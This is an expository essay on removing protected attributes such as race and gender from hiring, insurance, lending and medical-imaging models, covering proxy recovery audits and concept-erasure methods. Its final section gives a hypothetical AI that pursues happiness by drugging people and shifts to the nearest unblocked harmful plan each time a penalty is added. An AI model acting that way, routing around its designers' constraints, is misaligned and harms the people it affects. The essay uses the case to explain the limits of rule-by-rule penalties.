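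When job applications asked about criminal records, employers called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without, according to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary of the experiment.

Race affected callbacks much more after employers removed the box. At these employers, the callback rate for Black applicants was 10.7% before the law and 10.4% after, while the rate for white applicants rose from 11.5% to 14.8%. The gap grew from 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, to 4.4. White applicants had received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the law, and they received 43% more after it.

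The averages don't show how the effects differed by race and criminal record. After the law stopped employers from seeing records, white applicants with records received many more callbacks, while Black applicants with records gained much less. Black applicants without records could no longer show employers that they had none, and they received substantially fewer callbacks. White applicants without records did not see a similar drop.

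Employers didn't use the most accurate substitute for criminal records. A GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, but callback rates didn't differ between applicants with a GED and those with a diploma, according to J-PAL. An algorithm that learned to predict records from real data would have put weight on the GED. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers overestimate how much conviction rates differ by race.

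A known record lowered the callback rate by 5.2 points, which allows a rough estimate of how much employers would have to exaggerate. If employers who can't see records reduce an applicant's chances in proportion to the probability that he has one, then to widen the racial gap by 3.6 points, from 0.8 to 4.4, they would have to believe that the share of applicants with records is about 69 percentage points (3.6/5.2) higher among Black applicants than among white applicants. Employers may not follow such a simple rule. They might, for example, reject anyone above some level of suspicion, in which case a smaller misperception would be enough. But accurate statistical guessing is unlikely to explain a change this large.

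The experiment measured callbacks, the first stage of hiring, for young men in one kind of job. Research on overall employment has had mixed results. According to the Washington Examiner, the economists Shoag and Veuger concluded that the laws help low-skilled African American workers and probably harm women, who are less likely to have a conviction. The economist Jennifer Doleac found that Black and Hispanic men without college degrees were significantly less likely to have a job after the laws took effect.

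### Car insurance without gender

Young men have more expensive car accidents than young women, and British insurers used to charge them more. In March 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled in the *Test-Achats* case that insurers must stop setting different prices for men and women, and the ban took effect on 21 December 2012. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned insurers at the time about putting more weight on occupation. Charging builders more because they had more crashes could be indirect discrimination, because most builders are men. Using a trait like shoe size purely as a stand-in for gender would be unlawful.

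When an insurer stops using gender to set prices, occupation can gain weight even if the insurer isn't trying to infer gender. Suppose men cost £400 a year more to insure than women in the same job, and builders cost £50 a year more than other drivers of the same gender. Men make up 95% of builders and 45% of other drivers. An insurer that uses gender charges builders £50 extra. An insurer that doesn't use gender, and prices by average cost, charges them £50 + £400 × (0.95 − 0.45) = £250 extra.

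| Driver | Price above the base rate, gender allowed | Price above the base rate, gender banned |
|---|---|---|
| Male builder | £450 | £430 |
| Female builder | £50 | £430 |
| Other man | £400 | £180 |
| Other woman | £0 | £180 |

The ban achieves most of what its supporters wanted, reducing the average gap between what men and women pay from £409 to £45. But the few women who work as builders now pay £380 more, far more than other women do. As with Black applicants without a criminal record, the decision-maker can no longer see the fact that distinguished these women from others who share the proxy.

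Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, studied insurers' quotes and found that after the ban, prices for young drivers in male-dominated occupations rose relative to prices for those in female-dominated ones.

The rating agency Fitch disagreed that occupation was a proxy for gender. It argued that occupation reflects a person's driving habits and lifestyle, and that insurers used it long before the ban (Actuarial Post, *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*). In a 2011 survey, harbour pilots, most of them men, received lower quotes than state-enrolled nurses, most of them women. Owners of mobile discos paid the most, probably because they drive late at night, when a high proportion of fatal accidents happen.

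Fitch's evidence shows that occupation predicts claims for reasons other than gender, as in the builders example. McDonald's finding could still be right, because the ban may have led insurers to put more weight on a factor that was already legitimate. The survey took place before the ban, so it can't show whether this happened. Actuarial Post reports that a price index from the AA, a motoring association, suggested that insurers were putting more weight on occupation and other factors once they could no longer use gender.

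The same index shows that the ban changed prices. Premiums for women aged 17 to 22 rose by about 12%, while those for men of that age barely changed. So the substitutes didn't fully restore young women's discount, at least at first.

A widely quoted pair of figures seems to show the opposite for the market as a whole. According to WhichCar, British men paid £27 a year more than women before the ruling and £101 more within five years. Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination* attributes the £27 to the comparison site Confused.com but dates it to just after the ban. These are averages over different people with different cars and jobs, so the increase could have many causes. Proxies could explain why a gap survived the ban, but for it to nearly quadruple, something else must have changed, such as the data insurers collect or the cars men and women buy. WhichCar's explanation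 is that insurers began to examine claims in more detail. Newcastle University (2016) concluded that the ruling may have caused some adjustments in insurers' pricing.

After the ban, some insurers began to measure driving directly. One of them, Drive Like a Girl, sold insurance to both men and women who agreed to have a black box monitor their driving. Fitch considered a driver's own history the best predictor of claims and expected black boxes to predict them better once the devices became cheaper. With a black box, a careful young man can pay less than a reckless young woman, which was impossible when the insurer knew only their gender.

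### Mortgages and more flexible models

Unequal results after an input is removed don't prove that a system has reconstructed it from proxies. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of replacing a traditional statistical model with machine learning in mortgage lending, where neither model used race as an input. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change, and asked whether the new model was reconstructing race.

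The first of their two explanations is *triangulation*, in which the model combines permitted variables to infer a hidden attribute. Suppose blue borrowers default more often than red ones with the same income, and blue borrowers tend to have very low or very high incomes while red ones are in the middle. A model whose risk estimate is linear in income can't separate the two groups. A more flexible model can separate them by raising its estimate at both extremes, where blue borrowers are concentrated.

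The other explanation is *flexibility*. Suppose the risk of default is higher at both extremes of income, whatever a borrower's colour. A flexible model will fit this curve, and blue borrowers will again get higher risk estimates because more of them are at the extremes. The predictions could be the same as under triangulation, so a researcher needs data on race to tell the two explanations apart.

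Fuster and colleagues had such data for 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They compared a logistic regression, the traditional method, with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can find complicated combinations of variables. Both predicted whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. If the random forest did better mainly by reconstructing race, giving race to the logistic regression should produce most of the same improvement.

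In slides from September 2020, Fuster and colleagues divide the improvement in accuracy between adding race and switching to the random forest. When they added race first, it accounted for between 2% and 8% of the improvement, depending on how they measured accuracy, and the switch accounted for the rest. When they switched models first, adding race accounted for between 9% and 23%. The 23% is for precision, the share of predicted defaults that actually happen. On that measure, another version of the calculation attributes 9% to race alone and 22% to combinations of race with other variables, so triangulation, or inferring race from other variables, may have played a larger part there. In the published paper, they attribute the changes in interest rates primarily to the model's flexibility.

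The random forest was also modestly better than the best logistic regression at predicting whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic from the permitted variables, explaining 8.1% of the variation compared with 6.2%. Even 8.1% is too little information about race to affect the model's predictions much.

In the researchers' simulation of a competitive market, the random forest made mortgages available to more borrowers but made interest rates more unequal. The share of Black applicants who could get a mortgage rose from 77.7% to 79.3%. The average interest rate for Black borrowers also rose, from 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points above the market average, while the rate for white non-Hispanic borrowers fell slightly.

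This is good evidence against rerouting as the main cause of the change, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the logistic regression may already have used other variables as proxies for race. The loan data also had fairly few variables, such as income, credit score, loan size relative to property value, and state. A lender with thousands of variables might give a model more opportunity to triangulate race.

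Blocking race more thoroughly would reduce the gap if it comes from triangulation. But a gap that comes from flexibility would remain even if nobody could infer race from the data, because income and credit scores predict default for reasons that don't depend on race.

### A lender whose model did not recover enough

In another audit, the substitutes for race and gender were too weak, which caused a different problem. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform approved and priced loans automatically, using a model that didn't take race or gender as inputs.

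The researchers compared how profitable the loans were. If a lender estimates risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men therefore paid less than their risk warranted, and women paid more.

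Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gaps. The lender regarded Black borrowers and men as riskier and aimed for higher returns from them, which counts against the idea that it was being cautious and accepting lower returns on safer loans. The gaps also remained when the researchers estimated returns as if everyone had accepted the first offer, which counts against the idea that some groups were better at shopping around.

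The likely cause was error in the risk estimates. The platform didn't share its risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the same variables. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's model seems to have made the same errors, because among people who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers and women less often than men.

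Adding race and gender to the researchers' model corrected these errors. Approval rates would have fallen by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and risen by 1.5 points for women, and the average interest rate for Black borrowers would have risen by 0.8 points. However, American lending law prohibits lenders from using such a model.

If the remaining variables had fully encoded race and gender, the original model would not have made these errors. To that extent removal worked, and Black borrowers benefited. Women were worse off, as young women were when British insurers stopped using gender. The lender had little reason to care, because the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk was 0.665 without race and gender and 0.667 with them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judged by overall accuracy alone, the two variables would have seemed hardly to matter, but they noticeably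 changed what some groups paid.

The audit covers a single lender and provides no evidence about applicants whom that lender refused. It also estimated each borrower's race from their surname and address, and their gender from their first name. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that such estimates can make racial disparities look smaller than they are.

### What decides whether removal works

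When a designer removes an attribute from a simple linear model, the optimizer restores an average difference of γ × R² between the groups. Here γ is the difference the attribute makes to the prediction after the model accounts for every permitted variable, and R² is the share of the attribute's variation that the permitted variables can predict. In the builders example, γ is £400 and occupation predicts 9% of the variation in gender, so £36 of the remaining £45 gap comes from rerouting. The other £9 arises because more men are builders and builders cost more to insure.

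Removing an input works well if the input adds little to the predictions or if the remaining variables predict it poorly. Both seem to have been true in the mortgage data, where adding race barely improved the predictions and the other variables predicted only about 8% of the variation in race. Neither was true on Facebook. In the test with an all-female list, gender was exactly what distinguished the people on the list from other users, and most of that information could be recovered from the remaining data.

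A designer can reduce γ by directly measuring what the attribute was a proxy for, as insurers do with black boxes that record driving. Reducing R² means removing or altering more variables, many of which also have legitimate uses. For example, an insurer that stops asking about occupation can't use it to infer gender, but it also can't charge mobile disco owners more because they drive at night.

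The formula assumes that the decision-maker learns from accurate data. The employers in the "ban the box" experiment acted on beliefs about race that seem to have been wrong. Hiding a fact from decision-makers with mistaken beliefs can produce a larger gap than accurate proxies would, and it is hard to predict which substitute they will choose. J-PAL suggests that employers could also hide applicants' names from themselves, though nobody has tested adding this to "ban the box" in the United States.

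Whether removing an input has worked also depends on the goal. The fintech lender complied with a rule against using race and gender, but it didn't charge equal prices for equal risk. Equal average prices for each group would require constraining the prices themselves, because groups with different incomes and credit scores can be charged different prices even without rerouting.

Checking any of this requires data on the attribute that the designer removed. Facebook reports the age and gender of the people who see an ad, so Sapiezynski and colleagues could measure skews by age and gender directly. For race, they had to rely on voter records from one state. An organisation can avoid this problem by keeping the attribute in a separate dataset that auditors can use but the decision system can't.

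## Measuring what the remaining variables reveal, and erasing it

An organisation that keeps the blocked variable in a separate dataset can use that data to test a block before relying on it. In a *recovery audit*, the auditor trains a model to predict the blocked variable from everything the decision system still receives, then tests the model on people outside its training data. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures the strength of a dataset's proxies this way, using all the remaining features together. Such an audit could have shown before launch how much Facebook's audience tool could still learn about gender.

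### Scoring the audit

Accuracy is the share of people whose group the model predicts correctly. It can mislead when the groups differ in size. If 90% of people belong to one group, a model that always predicts that group is 90% accurate without using any information about the individuals.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1, whatever the sizes of the groups.

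*Mutual information* measures how much the remaining variables reduce uncertainty about the blocked one. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no variable with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The mutual information I(Z; X) is the uncertainty about Z minus the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. It is zero exactly when Z and X are independent. The proxy K in the opening worked example matched Z 90% of the time, which leaves H(0.9) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so K carries 0.53 bits about Z.

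| Remaining variables | Accuracy | AUC | Mutual information | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy that matches Z 60% of the time | 60% | 0.60 | 0.03 bits | 4% |
| One proxy that matches Z 90% of the time | 90% | 0.90 | 0.53 bits | 64% |
| Five independent 90% proxies | 99.1% | 0.999 | 0.96 bits | 97% |

Nothing a system computes from its inputs can contain more information about Z than the inputs do, so if the true mutual information between the inputs and Z were zero, no optimizer could restore any of the gap. But with many variables an auditor can't calculate the true value, and a model's score shows only what that model extracted. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from models, uses *V-information*, the amount a chosen family of models can extract, which is never more than the mutual information.

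A high score proves that the information is there, but a low score may only mean that the auditor's model was too weak to find it. The auditor's model should therefore be at least as capable as the system the block is meant to stop.

Some auditors have no record of the attribute and have to guess it. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) guessed race from last names in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. Measured with the guessed labels, the racial disparity in a model's predictions was 0.02, when the true disparity was above 0.10. Wrong labels mix the groups together, which usually makes them look more alike. If a fifth of the people in each guessed group belong to the other one, and the errors are unrelated to the predictions, a true gap of 0.10 shows up as 0.06. Zhu and colleagues correct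 for this by using three separate guessing models and estimating their error rates from how often they agree. The models can be fairly inaccurate, which also protects people's privacy.

### Why checking variables one at a time fails

Suppose Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance and K1 is a fair coin flip, also 0 or 1. Let K2 be the *exclusive-or* of K1 and Z, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The discussion of colliders used a similar pair of columns, a coin flip and a record of whether it matched the applicant's group. There are four equally likely cases:

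| K1 | K2 | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

An audit of either variable alone would show 50% accuracy, an AUC of 0.5 and zero bits of information, but the two together provide the full bit.

A designer who deletes the variables that correlate most with Z would have no reason to delete K1 or K2. Testing them together with a linear model wouldn't help, because every weighted sum of the two has an AUC of 0.5. The auditor needs a model that can use interactions between variables, such as a neural network.

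Checking every pair isn't enough either. If K1 and K2 are coin flips and K3 is the exclusive-or of K1, K2 and Z, no pair contains any information about Z, but all three together determine it. A dataset with 100 variables has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so training one flexible model on all the variables at once is more practical.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

*Partial information decomposition* is a general way to describe how variables share information. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced it because an older measure could be negative, which made it hard to interpret. For two variables A and B, it divides their joint information about Z into four parts:

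I(Z; A, B) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic.

Unique information is available from only one of the variables, redundant information from either, and synergistic information only from both together. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) gives examples of each. Shopping preferences may contain information about gender that an address doesn't. A zip code and a county may contain the same information about race. A single digit of a zip code may reveal nothing about race even if all the digits together reveal a lot.

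*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) gives an example in which A and B carry one bit each of unique, redundant and synergistic information about Z. Z consists of three independent bits, Z1, Z2 and Z3, and N is a coin flip. A contains Z1, Z2 and the exclusive-or of Z3 and N, while B contains Z2 and N. Z1 is unique to A, Z2 is redundant because both contain it, and Z3 is synergistic because recovering it takes both A and B.

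Real data rarely separate so neatly. An auditor can measure the information in A, in B and in the two together, but three measurements don't determine four unknowns, so the method needs a further definition. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) noted that there was no agreement on how to measure redundancy and synergy. Hamman and Dutta's experiments use this definition of the information unique to A:

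Uni(Z: A | B) = min I_Q(Z; A | B).

The minimum is over every joint distribution Q that preserves A's relationship to Z and B's relationship to Z. It is the least that A could add to B, given those two relationships. The other three parts follow by subtraction.

| Pair of variables | Each alone | Both together | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one 90% proxy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
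| Two independent 90% proxies | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| A coin flip and its exclusive-or with Z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The independent proxies have some synergy because whether they agree shows how far to trust them. The decomposition can also be used to predict the effect of deleting one variable, which removes its unique information and any synergy that depends on it but leaves the redundant information in the other. In the table, deleting one variable eliminates the information the exclusive-or pair provides, reduces the independent pair's from 0.74 bits to 0.53, and leaves the copies' unchanged. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) uses the decomposition to score subsets of features for their effects on accuracy and discrimination.

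Synergy can also hide a dependence in a system's decisions. Hamman and Dutta describe an employer who accepts only qualified applicants from one group and only unqualified applicants from the other. If half of each group is qualified, the acceptance rates are equal, so an audit of the decisions alone would find no information about group, but anyone who also knew which applicants were qualified could work out every applicant's group.

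### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, though radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and the models also worked on datasets they had not trained on.

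The researchers then tested which variables could explain how the models predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses with at most 0.61, and breast density with 0.54. Age, sex, disease and body size together reached only 0.65. The models still predicted race well when all their images came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

Degrading chest X-rays reduced the models' performance, but none of the degradations in this table brought it down to chance:

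| Images given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| At least 160 × 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Bone density information removed | 0.95 to 0.96 for Black patients |
| Noise added | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Regions that seemed most important covered | At least 0.67 |
| Reduced to 4 × 4 pixels | Above 0.60 |

The last figure is from *Reading Race* (2021), a preprint of the study. The researchers also filtered the images to keep only coarse structure or only fine texture, and models could still predict race when the filtering was so heavy that no anatomy was visible. Removing any one square of a three-by-three grid made little difference, and in most cases models did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image.

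So covering a few regions of an image won't stop a model from predicting race, because almost every region contains information about it. The source of that information is disputed, and it affects which blocks could work. *RadDiff* (2026) argues that race prediction from chest X-rays relies largely on non-biological factors, such as differences in how hospitals take the images. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, models predicted age and sex well at other institutions but not race, which they seemed to predict from other patient characteristics. If the information comes from how hospitals take images, they could reduce it by standardising their procedures.

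### Proxies that are available and proxies that are used

A recovery audit shows that information about the blocked variable is available, but not whether the decision system uses it. A diagnostic model could estimate race from an X-ray, but training would favor doing so only if it improved the model's diagnoses.

Examining what a model has learned comes closer to showing what information it uses. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a model to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays, froze the part that turns an image into numbers, and trained a new classifier to predict race from those numbers. This classifier's AUC was 0.64, far below that of models trained to recognise race. They also cite research in which such diagnostic models contained about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday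 photographs. The information about race in diagnostic models may therefore be mostly a by-product of processing images.

*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* found a smaller contrast. A model trained to predict race had an AUC of 0.95, while race classifiers built on three breast-density models had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.83. The result was about the same whether or not the density model's training data included patients of different races.

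Sutariya and Petersen also prepared the images in different ways before training. *Masking* blacks out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them, while *cropping* keeps a rectangle containing the lungs. On images from the training dataset, neither made much difference to race recovery. On a different dataset, both reduced it:

| Preparation | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
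| None | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Contrast equalisation | 0.624 | 0.738 |

Cropping was the best compromise because it hardly affected diagnosis. Another study, *Drop the shortcuts*, found that randomly altering images during training also made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

Even information inside a model might not influence its output, so the most direct test measures how much the output depends on the proxy. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, do this for insurance prices. Suppose an insurer can use age but not gender. Let h be the probability that a policyholder of a given age is a woman, and let W and M be the expected costs of insuring a woman and a man of that age. An insurer that doesn't know the policyholder's gender charges the average,

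price = hW + (1 − h)M.

Writing a prime for the rate of change with age, the price changes with age at the rate

[hW′ + (1 − h)M′] + h′(W − M).

The part in brackets is the *direct effect*, which captures how age changes the cost of insuring women and men. The rest is the *proxy effect*, which arises because the likely gender of the policyholder varies with age. The proxy effect is zero if age carries no information about gender or if women and men cost the same to insure.

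In a dataset of car insurance policies, women's expected claims were about 33% lower than men's, and older policyholders were slightly less likely to be women. For a policyholder whose chance of being a woman equals the portfolio average of 37%, the proxy effect of age is therefore about 0.08% of a man's price per year. When Abootalebi and colleagues made the link between age and gender ten times as strong, the proxy effects became about ten times as large, but the direct effects were still larger.

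Their other dataset had eleven categorical rating factors, so they couldn't take derivatives directly. They converted the categories into numbers, changed one factor at a time for 1,000 policyholders, and added up the direct and proxy effects along the path from the old profile to the new one. The factors partly predicted gender, with an AUC of 0.620, but the median proxy effect was only 0.24% of the average premium, compared with 9.6% for the median direct effect. Gender had little influence on prices partly because women's expected claims were only 7.7% higher than men's once the model accounted for the other factors.

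A recovery audit alone would have made this insurer's problem look worse than it was. However, the derivative-based measure describes only one fitted model. The recovery audit is a better guide to what an optimizer might do after retraining, since a new model could make more use of the same proxies.

### Adversarial removal and its early failures

If the audit finds that the remaining variables reveal too much about the protected attribute, the designer can try to erase that information. An early approach, *adversarial removal*, trains three networks together. An encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, called a representation. A classifier uses the representation for the main task, and an adversary uses it to predict the protected attribute. Training adjusts the encoder to help the classifier and hurt the adversary, which designers hoped would remove information about the attribute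 from the representation.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on tweets. The main task was to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker network to recover the attribute.

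| Main task | Attribute | Recovery without adversarial training | Recovery with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same data. It probably succeeded because the encoder only had to defeat the adversary it was training against, which it could do by changing how it stored the information. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of adversaries reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

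In *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues later repeated Elazar and Goldberg's mention experiments and found that the attacker did poorly on new tweets. Some of the apparent leak therefore came from patterns peculiar to the original sample. This doesn't settle the sentiment case, in which Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had recovered race for 59.7% of unseen tweets. A convincing audit needs both a new attacker and new data.

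Removing a single direction also proved too weak. A *word embedding* represents each word as a list of numbers, placing words with similar uses close together. Researchers had measured a word's gender bias by its position along the line from "she" to "he", and removed that bias by erasing the direction or training embeddings to avoid it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested one method of each kind.

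"Lipstick on a Pig" tested word embeddings after two methods of removing gender bias, Hard Debiasing and GN-GloVe. A clustering algorithm sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the words' original bias for 92.5% of words after Hard Debiasing and 85.6% after GN-GloVe. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words recovered the original bias of other words with 88.88% and 96.53% accuracy, respectively. Gender was redundantly encoded in the distances between words. For example, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

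### Linear erasure

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) guarantees that after erasure, no linear model can predict the concept better than a constant guess, provided the measure of error is convex, as the usual ones are. The paper proves that this holds if and only if every class has the same average representation, or equivalently, if every number in the representation has zero covariance with the concept.

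A linear model's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation, so groups with the same average representation have the same average score. With a convex error measure, varying the score around that average can't reduce the average error.

The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average representation. LEACE subtracts the average and multiplies by W, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. P then keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original representation. Among all linear ways of equalising the averages, including those that add a constant, this one changes the data least in terms of squared distance.

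For the five independent proxies that each match Z 90% of the time, LEACE subtracts the average of the five readings from each one. If the readings are +1, +1, +1, +1 and −1, their average is 0.6, and they become 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −1.6. A linear model can no longer learn anything about Z from the adjusted readings.

A non-linear model can still recover some information about Z after erasure. For example, it can infer from four small positive numbers and one large negative number that most of the readings were +1. The values all become zero only when all five readings agree, which happens 59% of the time. The best non-linear reader identifies Z correctly about 70% of the time and restores 38% of the gap, compared with 97% before erasure. LEACE leaves the exclusive-or pair unchanged because K1 and K2 already have zero covariance with Z.

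He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee holds exactly only for the sample from which the designer calculated the averages. A fully trained linear model will have an AUC of 0.5 on that sample by construction, so that score is not evidence that the erasure works on new people. A useful test needs new data and should include non-linear attackers.

### Non-linear erasure

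According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), preventing non-linear predictors from recovering an erased concept was largely an open problem. The paper warned that transforming the representation non-linearly can damage unrelated information. Its own method learns linear projections, but aims to make the concept's classes indistinguishable even to non-linear predictors.

*Perfect erasure* requires zero mutual information between the representation and the concept, so that no reader of any kind can recover the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the conditions under which this is possible and an upper limit on how much other information can survive. This limit can be severe. If the only remaining variable is K, a yes-or-no proxy, any fixed rule that transforms K either keeps its two values distinct, which preserves all its information about Z, or merges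 them, which destroys all the information in K. The paper also studies relaxed erasure, which permits limited leakage to keep more information.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows that, under ideal conditions, a concept can be erased perfectly without losing any unrelated information. The method uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the input into a representation and a decoder reconstructs the input from it. The decoder also receives the concept separately, so the encoder doesn't have to store it. If the representation is independent of the concept and the decoder can still reconstruct the input exactly, the representation has kept all the information unrelated to the concept.

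Both conditions are hard to meet with real data. For example, to reconstruct K from Z, the encoder would have to record whether K matches Z. But its only input is K, so it can't determine when they match.

### What erasure costs

Erasing information about Z also reduces accuracy if that information helps predict the target. In the opening example with the single proxy K, erasing everything about Z would raise the squared error, excluding noise, from 0.36 to 1. Using 0.4K instead of 0.8K halves the gap between the groups and raises the error to only 0.52. Removing the first half of the gap therefore adds 0.16 to the error, while removing the second half adds 0.48.

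An attribute that has little to do with the target can sometimes be erased with almost no loss of accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg trained a model to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, on data balanced so that race was unrelated to mentions. Adversarial training reduced the leak of race, and accuracy on the main task was 81.5% with it and 81.2% without it.

A designer can also constrain the predictions directly. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) note that requiring predictions to be completely independent of the attribute can severely reduce accuracy. They instead minimise the prediction error plus λ times a measure of the difference between groups, where a larger λ puts more weight on equality. Depending on the measure, this either adjusts everyone's predictions gradually or equalises them for only some people.

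The analysis also shows that the best fair predictor without access to the attribute implicitly infers it from the other features, because it has to estimate who belongs to which group to cancel out the difference between groups. A designer who forbids any use of proxies for Z may therefore also prevent the most accurate correction.

He and colleagues found that a further conflict arises when the sensitive attribute correlates with the task. In their medical example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube. Suppose 70% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 10% of those without one. The diagnosis alone would then predict the tube with an AUC of 0.8. A designer may accept that inference but want to prevent the image from revealing anything more about the tube.

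That would require patients with the same diagnosis to have the same average representation, with or without a tube. Call the average m₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for the rest. The overall average would be 0.7m₁ + 0.3m₀ for patients with a tube and 0.1m₁ + 0.9m₀ for those without. LEACE makes the overall averages equal, which here requires m₁ = m₀, and then a linear model can't detect a collapsed lung. So a designer who wants a linear model to still detect the diagnosis has to choose between equal averages overall and equal averages within each diagnosis.

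He and colleagues tested this on hospital X-rays. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the erased representations predicted the tube less accurately than someone who knew only the diagnosis. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, but an auditor who saw only the first result might have concluded that the images revealed nothing extra. The researchers then changed LEACE to equalise the averages within each diagnosis. With this change, linear models regained most of the accuracy they had lost under LEACE on the medical task, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

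## Forbidding behaviours one at a time

A designer can penalise a specific unwanted behaviour, or close the loophole that makes it possible, instead of limiting the information available to the system. Designers usually do this after they have seen the behaviour, so the block covers what the system has already done and may miss what it does next.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

In a hypothetical case, programmers build an AI to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. The AI switches to cocaine. When they have listed every known drug, it looks for a new one. They forbid it to drug anyone by force, and it considers building a separate machine to administer the drugs, then paying people to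 do so, then running advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each penalty stops only the plan it describes, and the AI moves to the nearest unblocked strategy.

A penalty lowers the scores of the plans it covers and leaves all others unchanged. Suppose the best acceptable plan scores 60 and forty harmful plans score between 61 and 100. Penalising the top harmful plan makes the second one the best choice, and the optimizer chooses the acceptable plan only when the penalties cover all forty. A more capable system may discover further harmful plans that score above 60, and these would need penalties too. If someone finds an acceptable plan that scores 90, only the harmful plans that score above 90 need penalties.

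The argument assumes that the AI chooses acts by their consequences, or by some other search in which a similar act can meet the same criterion. It also assumes a rich domain, one with too many options near the forbidden one for anyone to describe them all. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because if a program has to avoid the centre square, its designer can check the other eight and confirm that none works almost like the centre.

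The last assumption is that nobody can specify exactly what the AI should value. Chess, by contrast, has far too many positions to list, but a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so its designers don't have to keep patching a definition of winning. Even a single word like "poisonous" covers a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary. A rule that excluded every bad way of making people happy would have to contain most of what people care about, and a designer who could write that rule could use it as the goal.

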